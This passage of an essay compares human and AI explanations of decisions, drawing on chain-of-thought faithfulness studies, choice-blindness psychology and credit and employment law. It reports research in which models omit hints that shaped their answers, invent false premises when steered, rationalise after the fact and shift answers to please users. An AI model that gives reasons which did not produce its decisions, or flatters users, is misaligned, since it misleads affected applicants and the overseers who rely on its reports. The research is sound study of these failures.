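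Cox and colleagues then pushed the models towards the opposite answer by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to their activations as they wrote. This often worked, and worked better than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Some models invented facts to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Some of the reasoning was incoherent, especially when the push was strong.

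The invented facts are striking because they appeared before the final answer and supported it. However, Cox and colleagues admit that they kept steering the model while it wrote the answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly. They also tested a model trained to reason at length, and had some success in predicting its answers but very little in changing them.

### Why the tests give different results

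Tests of whether AI reasoning is faithful measure different things, which is partly why there is no single rate of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes completeness, where the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, from necessity, where changing the reasoning changes the answer. Adding hints to the prompt tests completeness, and deleting parts of the reasoning tests necessity. A model could disclose a hint in reasoning that its answer didn't depend on, or it could depend on every sentence of its reasoning and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer.

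The difficulty of the task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do well without it, and other work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This fits the difference between social judgements and logic, and between reviews with one clue and reviews with conflicting clues. It also means that a model's account may be least informative in the easy cases that make up most of a bank's work.

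A bank therefore can't rely on a published figure for its model. It would have to use its own applications to test for the influences it worries about, for example by changing the address on an application and checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention the address.

### Whether people and models fail in the same way

Experiments on people and models sometimes produce similar results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that followed the order of the options without mentioning it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the right-most stockings and gave quality as their reason. But the evidence about a single decision is stronger for models, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint.

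The model that described Messi as a basketball player resembles the man who said he liked earrings after the experimenter had swapped the photographs, but he had already made his choice when the experimenter deceived him about it. Cox and colleagues changed the model's answer while the model was writing it, and the false premise came before the answer. A closer human parallel is an officer who dislikes an address and then reads the rest of the file looking for problems.

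Cox and colleagues call inventing false premises "confabulation". But a false statement about Messi's career is not an account of anyone's reasons, and these experiments don't show whether anything a model writes is sincere.

Other experiments test how models reason towards a conclusion they have already been given. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a question and its answer, and had it write the reasoning in between. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer had more influence on which word came next. This shows that rationalisation can increase even when its obvious signs are removed. Peng and colleagues draw an analogy with people who are told not to think about something and have to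 keep it in mind to avoid it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most models gave very similar reasoning even when they reached opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. GPT-4o was the only clear exception. The other models resembled the people in the park who argued for the opposite of their own moral opinions. However, similar wording is a crude measure of similar reasoning, because adding "not" to one sentence can reverse an argument.

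The causes may also differ. The split-brain patient P.S. gave a false reason because the part of his brain that spoke had not seen the snowy scene, so asking him to say more would not have revealed it. GPT-OSS-120B usually had the hint in its chain of thought but left it out of its final answer. A bank might therefore be able to recover such information by keeping the chain of thought or asking for a fuller answer.

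Defenders of the equal opacity argument need to show that AI systems' explanations are at least as accurate as people's. These results can't establish that, because Morris and colleagues measured how well renters knew their own priorities, while Young counted how many influential hints the models disclosed. A fair comparison would give people and models the same choices and the same hidden influences, then judge both sets of reasons in the same way. The results on position come closest to this, since position influenced both the shoppers and the early models, and neither group mentioned it.

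## Whether giving a reason changes later decisions

Suppose that a week after blaming Steve's debts in his letter, the loan officer gets an application from Nadia, who has equally heavy debts but lives in a street he likes. Before he wrote to Steve, he would have approved her loan. Now he remembers the letter and turns her down, so a reason that did not cause Steve's refusal has helped cause Nadia's. Peters thinks people often come to act on the reasons they have given, whereas a false reason from an explanation tool does not affect a black box's later outputs in this way. Peters thinks this difference counts against the equal opacity argument.

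### Reasons as commitments

Philosophers usually treat self-knowledge as detecting what is already in one's mind. Peters draws on others who think that statements about one's own mind also help to shape it, which they call mindshaping. Someone who says "I believe the shop is closed" takes on the role of a person who believes that. Others expect her to say the same if they ask again, and they may criticise her if she then sets off to buy milk there. People learn as they grow up to match their actions to their words, so such a statement can become more accurate after someone makes it.

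In Peters's main example, a recruiter rejects an applicant and says that the CV shows too little relevant work experience. Soon afterwards, without having learned anything new, she makes a conflicting decision, such as hiring someone with just as little experience. Her colleagues would probably accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters thinks this reaction would be hard to explain if she had only been reporting a fact about the past.

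The recruiter's commitment cannot change why she rejected the first applicant, but it can influence her next decision, along with whatever influenced her before. LIME does not affect a black-box model's later decisions, because it queries the model without changing it. Engineers would also have little reason to make the model follow the explanation. They chose a complex model for its accuracy, and Peters argues that forcing it to follow a simple formula would make it less accurate.

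He worries that people will not notice the difference. When a GP says she is prescribing flu medication because a patient is sneezing and has a headache, the patient assumes that she will keep treating those symptoms as signs of flu. If an AI system gives the same explanation, the patient may assume the same about the system, with much less justification.

Peters also argues that if people were usually wrong about their reasons, they would often act inconsistently with those reasons, and others would often complain. Such complaints are fairly rare, but this is weak evidence because people can only complain about inconsistencies they can see. Steve doesn't know that Nadia exists, and rejected applicants seldom compare CVs with the person who got the job.

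Even when mindshaping works, it doesn't help the person who received the false reason. Steve's letter is still wrong about why the bank refused him. Mindshaping can also cause a bad reason to be used again, since an officer who had blamed Steve's unlucky birthday might feel bound to count birthdays against other people.

### Choosing the swapped photograph again

Peters's experimental evidence comes from studies of choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the swapped-photograph trick with forty people to test whether they would later keep to the false choice. After explaining some of their choices and rating those faces, participants went through every pair again with no swaps.

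| Pairs | Participants chose the same face as the first time |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap that the participant detected | 82.5% |
| Swap that the participant did not detect | 43.8% |

Peters writes that participants "kept selecting" the face they had given reasons for choosing. After an undetected swap, they did so about 56% of the time and otherwise went back to the face they had originally preferred. The effect is still large, because people changed their minds on only 7% of the pairs when there was no swap.

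A second experiment made it unlikely that people simply preferred a face they had looked at for longer. Twenty participants spent ten seconds looking at faces they knew they had rejected, and afterwards they stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time. Twenty others, who had explained a swapped photograph, did so 61.6% of the time.

These people believed they had chosen the face and also explained why, so the experiments can't show whether the explanation had any effect beyond that of the belief. The second choice also came in the same session. Taya and colleagues found a similar shift in preferences for faces, but it had disappeared a week later.

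### Political opinions after a week

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of believing an altered answer was one's own from the effect of explaining it. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people at a Swedish university used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Everyone read these answers aloud and said whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement, but only half also had to explain why. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

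Participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table combines both experiments and gives approximate estimates for altered answers that participants had accepted as their own.

| What participants did with the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read it aloud | 20 points | 10 points |
| Read it aloud and explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

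After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original opinion. For answers that the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

Peters takes this as a sign that giving reasons makes an attitude more solid. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the answers that people corrected. Strandberg and colleagues randomly chose who had to explain, but participants decided which answers to accept, so the accepted answers in the two groups may not have been comparable. When the researchers counted all the altered answers, the extra shift from explaining was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer also did not shift further.

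### Self-government or suggestion

Mindshaping requires people to govern themselves by what they have said, but Strandberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people work out their opinions partly from what they believe they said before. A participant who sees that she apparently disagreed with a policy has some evidence that she disagrees with it, and hearing herself argue against it gives her more. If she trusts her memory and the false record equally, her new answer should fall about halfway between the two. Participants' answers a few minutes later fell roughly there. Strandberg and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to strange evidence. They say public commitment may also have contributed, but they did not test it. Both groups stated a position aloud to the experimenter, and nobody held them to it during the following week.

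False information can have lasting effects even when people have not taken a position that others could hold them to. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted an altered answer gave a different answer on a later memory questionnaire in 70% of cases, almost always in the direction of the alteration. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this, although they had previously denied it.

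The effect on voting seems to vary. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to favour the opposite political camp, then asked again how they would vote. Voters detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and some changed their voting intentions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used a similar method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident in altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they may have retained some trace of their original opinion.

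All these results concern opinions or choices, but Peters's claim is about reasons. The recruiter's statement about work experience is supposed to affect how she treats new applicants, whereas Johansson, Strandberg and their colleagues showed people the same faces and policies again. In a closer test, researchers would lead people to cite experience as their reason for rejecting an applicant, then give them new CVs in which one applicant had more experience and another had better education. Half would know that a colleague was going to compare their decisions with their stated reason. If mainly those people kept favouring experience, that would point to commitment rather than suggestion as the explanation.

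### What rationalising might be for

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that inventing reasons for an action and then adopting them can be useful. People often act from instinct, habit or social norms without working out what would serve their goals. But those influences can contain useful information, because evolution or experience has shaped them. When someone rationalises, she works backwards from what she did to beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Those beliefs and desires did not cause her action, but adopting them may help her reason about the next case.

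A new loan officer might copy her colleagues' habit of phoning every applicant's employer. When a customer asks why, she says that people exaggerate their incomes. This had never occurred to her, but it may well be why the practice survived. She can also use this reason to decide what to do about a self-employed applicant, who has no employer to phone, which she couldn't do from the habit alone. Peters describes the opposite change, in which reasons that a doctor learned in training become habits. He accepts that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

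Several critics reject Cushman's optimism. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalising might give people access to useful intuitions but denies that it is usually right, because its value depends on the subject matter. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) warns that people who adopt false beliefs about the world will plan badly. The officer who disliked Steve's address might come to believe that everyone in that neighbourhood is a poor risk, and lose the bank good customers. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts that rationalisation is as well established as Cushman assumes.

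Others think rationalising is mainly useful socially. Sarnecka suggests that it makes people more predictable and therefore more attractive to cooperate with, which is close to Peters's view. Altay and Mercier (2020) say the data do not show that it improves people's reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalise to protect their reputations, and that their reasons then affect their behaviour because others hold them accountable.

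This fits a broader theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people evolved to give reasons in order to justify themselves and persuade others, and to judge the reasons others give them. If so, people should judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this by showing people their own earlier arguments about logic problems as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it.

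If Mercier and Sperber are right, Steve's officer is the wrong person to check his own letter, because he will probably find it convincing. He is most likely to keep to it if he expects a colleague to compare it with his next decision.

### Institutions that hold people to their reasons

This strengthens Maclure's point about judicial norms and social checks. A judge who gives written reasons knows that lawyers can quote them back to her in the next case and that an appeal court may read them. These checks make her reasons more dependable, even though she may have no special insight into her own mind. Peters agrees that institutions matter, but objects that Maclure seems to accept that individuals without such support are as opaque as AI systems. Peters thinks individuals also regulate themselves. So far, the experiments support the idea that what people believe they said can change their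 later answers more than they support the idea that people govern themselves by their reasons.

The more that institutions keep later decisions consistent with the reasons given, the less this consistency separates people from AI. A bank could keep its officers' letters and compare them every month with new decisions. It would then find Nadia's case if an officer approved her loan. It could do the same with a model's explanations and retrain the model when they didn't match its outputs. Peters compares only one person with one AI system and sets aside combinations of a model and the people who check it, but a bank that uses a model has staff who could do that checking.

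### Reasons in a language model's context

Peters wrote in 2022 about black boxes with separate explanation tools, and his contrast still holds for LIME and SHAP. A language model is different because the same network produces both the decision and the reasons, and each new word depends on the text before it. Suppose a bank employee asks a model about Steve, the model rejects him, citing his debts, and the employee then asks about Nadia in the same conversation. The sentence about Steve's debts is then part of the input for the decision about Nadia and could affect it.

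Cox and colleagues showed that misleading reasoning can change a model's answer, but they altered only the reasoning behind that answer. They did not have a model explain one decision and then make another. That experiment would be the proper comparison with the loan officer.

Any such influence also ends with the conversation, unless the bank saves the text. If the bank handles each application in a separate conversation, Steve's letter cannot affect Nadia's result. The bank could add earlier reasons to later prompts, but then any resulting consistency would be the bank's doing.

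Even within a conversation, a user may push the model away from what it said. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how models change their answers to suit a user's stated beliefs, even when those beliefs are irrelevant to the task. They also cite evidence that models often say on questionnaires that they have good traits, but do not reliably show those traits in their later behaviour.

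### Training for self-consistency

Pres and colleagues propose training models to be consistent with themselves. Developers usually score each output separately, so a model can give answers that look fine one at a time but conflict with one another. Pres and colleagues would add a score, φ, for how well a group of outputs fits together. In one version, training tries to make this total as large as possible:

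usual training score + λ × average of φ

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. In many of the examples, φ is 0 when the outputs are consistent and −1 when they are not. Suppose a model's stated rule is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed half their income, but it actually refuses everyone from one street.

| Applicant | Repayments exceed half of income | Lives in the street | Model's decision | φ |
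|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Yes | Yes | Refuse | 0 |
| Nadia | Yes | No | Approve | −1 |
| Tomas | No | Yes | Refuse | −1 |
| Grace | No | No | Approve | 0 |

The average is −0.5, and training could raise it to 0 in two ways. It could change the account, so that the model said it refused people from that street. Pres and colleagues call this self-description. Steve would then get a true account of the decision, but the decision would still be bad. Training could instead change the decisions, so that the model refused Nadia and approved Tomas, which Pres and colleagues call self-alignment. This is the closer parallel to mindshaping, because the behaviour changes to fit the stated reason.

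The score does not favour either solution. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everyone and saying so. Pres and colleagues recognise that training for consistency alone could produce useless answers, so they recommend combining it with ordinary training for helpfulness.

The paper by Pres and colleagues is a proposal that draws on other people's experiments. In some of those experiments, researchers trained models to describe themselves more accurately, for instance by stating a level of confidence that matched how often they were right. Developers have also used models' judgements of their own outputs to improve performance on tasks such as writing summaries. The paper suggests going further and training models to behave as they claim to. It does not show that a model trained this way would treat Nadia according to the reason it gave Steve.

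They also report Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can make models more inclined to agree with users, at least in models built to study the problem. People judging whether an account fits the behaviour may be misled by one that only sounds plausible. An average score could also hide a false account, since φ would average only −0.1 for the income rule in the postcode example.

### Whether consistency amounts to commitment

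If self-consistency training worked well, a model's reasons might predict its decisions better than a loan officer's reasons predict the officer's own. That could be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether paying off her debts would get her a loan.

Peters also uses "commitment" to mean that someone who gives a reason accepts that others may hold her to it. If Tomas showed the officer Steve's letter and asked why the bank had refused him when his debts were so small, the officer would have to change the decision, point to a relevant difference or admit that the letter was wrong, or else risk his reputation. A model might produce a suitable reply to the same challenge, but it has no standing with colleagues to lose, and its next conversation could start without any record of the exchange.

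The bank does have a reputation to lose, and it can change the model. It could commit itself to the debt rule by publishing the rule, checking the model's decisions against it and correcting any that didn't follow it. Tomas could then hold the bank to the rule, whether or not a model can commit itself to anything.

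## What the law accepts as a reason for a decision

Courts regularly decide whether to accept the reasons that officials, employers and lenders give for their decisions. Some of those reasons played no part in the decision, so legal practice is a good test of whether such reasons can justify one. Babic and colleagues think the way appeal courts work supports their view.

### How appeal courts treat a judge's reasons

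In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. According to Babic and colleagues, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, she assesses the reasons in his written opinion and does not ask what really moved him. They give the example of a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. Whether the judge's answer is persuasive depends partly on how well the wetlands connect to rivers, but not on whether the judge wants to protect wetlands. They allow one exception, for the extreme case where there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

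American courts sometimes accept reasons supplied after the fact. An appeal court can uphold a ruling for a reason the trial judge never gave, as long as the result was right. Courts are even more lenient towards legislatures. If someone challenges an ordinary economic law as arbitrary, judges ask whether any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court called it "entirely irrelevant" whether that reason had actually motivated the legislature.

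In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar approach to an opaque scoring tool. Eric Loomis objected to his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score, which he could not check. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other grounds that supported it, and told judges to state such grounds in future. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites the case as one where courts accepted an unexplained system because a separate rationale existed. But the separate grounds show only that the sentence was defensible, not that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score.

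Appeal courts can mostly ignore a judge's motives because other rules deal with them earlier. Judges must step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake or might reasonably seem biased, and they hear evidence and argument in public. The loan officer who refused Steve faced no such checks. An appeal court can supply its own legal reason only because it has the authority to answer legal questions. If the result depends on whether a witness was lying and the trial court never decided that, the appeal court generally has to send the case back.

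### Agencies and the grounds they gave

That limit on appeal courts is the basis of a stricter rule for government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on what it took to be settled court-made rules about people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not justify the refusal. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with such reorganisations, but the Court would not consider that argument because the SEC had not based its order on it.

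The SEC looked at the case again, reached the same result and this time cited its experience. In 1947 the Court upheld the order. The first order had failed even though the same good reason was already available, because the SEC had not relied on it. The Court explained that Congress had given this judgement to the SEC, so a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the SEC's decision for it.

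*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied the rule to reasons that came from the agency itself. In 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She relied on the attorney general's opinion that the programme was unlawful. After a judge gave the department a chance to explain the decision better, her successor added new policy reasons. The Supreme Court disregarded them by five votes to four and found the original decision inadequate. The majority said that the department could elaborate on its first reason or make a new decision, but could not add new reasons to the original decision. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed because he thought the ban covered only arguments that lawyers invent during a court case, and that the head of an agency should be free to give a fuller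 official explanation.

A fresh decision makes someone in authority consider the new reason and take responsibility for it, even if it may look like a formality, as the SEC's second order suggests. If a bank followed this rule, it could not defend its refusal of Steve by pointing to debts that the officer never read about. It could, however, reopen the file, have somebody weigh the debts and refuse him again because of them.

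These cases hold agencies to their official grounds, which may differ from the officials' private motives. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court had said that nobody should have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he reached a decision. The Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it.

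The Court held that the evidence in front of Ross could reasonably have supported the question. It sent the decision back anyway, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave seemed contrived. The case therefore belongs with Steve's letter in the disputed cell, where the reason is good but did not produce the decision. The ruling is narrow, however. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with a policy in mind and have further reasons they don't mention. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

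### False reasons in employment cases

Employment law often deals with insincere reasons. An American worker who claims discrimination usually starts with basic evidence, such as being qualified for a job that went to someone outside the worker's protected group. The employer must then state a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, who was 57, for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate, and the Supreme Court held that the jury could infer age discrimination partly from the company's false reason. A jury does not have to draw that inference. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons but thought the real one might have been a personal grudge, which discrimination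 law does not forbid.

An employer who honestly acted on a foolish or mistaken reason has generally not discriminated. This is the opposite of Babic and colleagues' position, because a reason can be a defence only if it actually motivated the employer, however good or bad it is.

*McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) is the closest case to Steve's. A newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, aged 62, and said it was cutting costs. She sued for age discrimination, and while giving evidence she admitted she had copied confidential company papers. The newspaper said it would have dismissed her at once if it had known. The Supreme Court assumed this was true but let her claim go ahead, because the employer could not have been motivated by something it did not know.

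The copied papers still limited her remedy. The Court said that someone in her position should not normally get her job back, and that back pay should generally run only until the employer found out about the copying. Courts could treat Steve the same way if the officer had refused him because of his ethnicity. The debts the officer had not read about would not excuse the bank, but they would be a good argument against ordering it to lend him the money. This approach fits the moral argument that a decision can wrong someone because of its basis, while giving the later reason some weight.

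### Why the rules differ

The rules differ because each kind of review has a different purpose. In an appeal on a point of law, the court decides whether the law supports the result, so anyone can supply the legal argument, and it is just as valid if made after the decision. In a discrimination claim, the court decides whether race, age or sex affected how someone was treated, and arguments about the merits cannot settle that. When a court reviews an agency's decision, it checks whether the body that Congress chose has used its judgement, so the reason has to be the agency's own.

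Courts also consider the burdens of inquiring into motives. Questioning judges and ministers about their private thoughts would take up their time and discourage frank discussion. Members of a legislature may have voted for different reasons, so there might be no single motive to find. Lawyers in employment cases do question managers about their motives, since there is often no other way to uncover discrimination.

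A loan refusal resembles the employment cases more than it resembles an appeal. The bank chooses whether to lend, the law forbids certain grounds for refusal, and Steve has no public hearing or written record to rely on. Inquiring into a model's motives would not embarrass it or waste its time, although the inquiry may be technically difficult and may expose trade secrets.

### Credit refusals in the United States

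American law already governs what a lender must put in Steve's letter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

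The commentary also requires officers who use their own judgement to give reasons that relate to factors they actually reviewed in the applicant's record. Steve's officer never read about the debts, so his letter breaks the rule. A candid statement that the debts made refusal the right decision would also break it. American credit law therefore holds people and models to the same standard, as defenders of the equal opacity argument want, but that standard is higher than the one they propose.

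A lender that refuses a loan must give its reasons in a letter, but it does not have to justify them. It can write "length of residence" without saying how that counted against the applicant. It must disclose a factor that it relied on, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying the loan.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing which factors to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here are some invented figures for one applicant.

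| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 | 42 | 17 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 |

The first method makes debts the main reason and gives income almost no weight, while the second ranks income first. SHAP reports also vary with the choice of comparison. Under the rule, lenders have some freedom to choose which true reason to stress, but they may not cite a factor the system never scored. In the postcode example, every letter that gave income as the reason would be unlawful.

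The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximations. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

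Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as part of a group of 67 documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them in June 2026. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

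The Act and the regulation remain in force after the withdrawal, so a lender still has to give its actual reasons. However, it no longer has the bureau's official view on whether a LIME report is good enough. Lenders may therefore take more risks with such reports, and courts will have to rely on the older text of the Act and the regulation.

### A score that contradicted the refusal

The EU's Court of Justice considered the same question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight,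 and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

The information that CK received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by an Austrian court said that CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check this information.

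The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR gave her the right to contest the decision, which she could not do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. If the actual profile differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the company had to explain the difference. The complexity of the process did not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

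But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the postcode example, a low-income applicant in a refused area would then learn that earning more would have made no difference.

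CK also wanted to verify the explanation. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy, or holding other people's data, must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the individual may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever a trade secret was involved. An individual may therefore have to rely on an official to confirm that the company's explanation is true.

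Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could meet this kind of duty for a large language model. Their example is a Canadian bill that would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". The Court of Justice did not rule on language models, but it left companies little room to argue that they cannot explain a system's decisions. If a company cannot say which of a person's data affected the result, the ruling probably means that it should not use the system for such decisions.

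The right has important gaps. Smith (2025) points out in *If transparency is the solution* that the GDPR's protection covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and that explaining one refusal of benefits may not reveal a bias that runs through the whole system. The Court of Justice narrowed the first gap in 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right would still not cover a refusal by Steve's officer, which involves no score.

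### Two newer European rights

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act lists recruitment and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

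Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the amendment it seems to have applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until those rules apply.

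For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive matters more than Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Member states must apply the Directive's rules from 20 November 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the three EU regulations that the July law changed, and the Directive is not among them, so that law did not move this date.

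Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances.

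### Górski's case for adding a legal justification

The Directive does not define "logic", and Górski argues that the explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He first argues that engineers designed most explanation methods for other engineers. A man of 55 who learns that his age contributed 40% towards a refusal can do little with that figure. Górski cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret such output. In one, an AI system marked the passages that most affected its classification of a text, but lawyers are used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

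Górski then applies the distinction between discovery and justification to the courts. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. A Polish judge who consults an expert cannot justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that buys a score from an agency. The bank's refusal letter should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms and the reasoning that leads to the refusal.

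Górski finds some support in official texts. Article 18(8) mentions the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, organisations should say which categories of data they used and why they considered them relevant. Górski also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision.

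Some courts have read the GDPR much more narrowly. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only the weights that a system gave each factor across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. This protects trade secrets but could mislead an applicant, since income might carry half the weight overall while a missed payment decided her case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes this reading hard to maintain, because CK was entitled to know how the company had reached her result. Górski does not discuss the judgment, although it supports that part of his argument.

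A more moderate reading, which is easier to defend, requires the lender to give a true and intelligible account of the individual decision but not a legal argument for it. The phrase "actually applied" refers to what happened, and "significance and effects" can mean how much the score counted and what followed from it. Article 18(3) separately governs which information a lender may use, and the consumer can test whether the lender complied by asking for a review. Separating the duty to explain from the limits on information also makes both easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a factor affected the score, but a letter full of legal argument might persuade a reader who learns little from it about what the system did.

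Górski's evidence supports plain language more strongly than it supports legal justification. His own survey of methods includes explanations of what would have reversed a decision, such as cancelling some credit cards. Such an explanation is causal, and an applicant can act on it, provided it is true.

Justification becomes more useful once the applicant knows the real factor. The man of 55 who learns that his age counted against him will want to know whether that is lawful and why the lender thinks it relevant. The guidelines that Górski cites cover both which data the organisation used and why those data were pertinent. This is stricter than what Babic and colleagues demand, because the justification has to defend the factors that actually produced the decision. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft such letters using explicit logical rules, but warns that they can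 present false information as fact. A bank would have to check each draft against its scoring system.

### What each duty requires

The table shows what each rule demands on the readings that seem best supported.

| Rule | Must the account give the actual ground? | Must it show that the decision was acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal on a point of law | No, unless there is evidence of something like a bribe | Yes |
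| Review of a US agency | Yes, in the sense of the official ground at the time | Yes |
| US employment discrimination | Yes | No, an honest but foolish reason is a defence |
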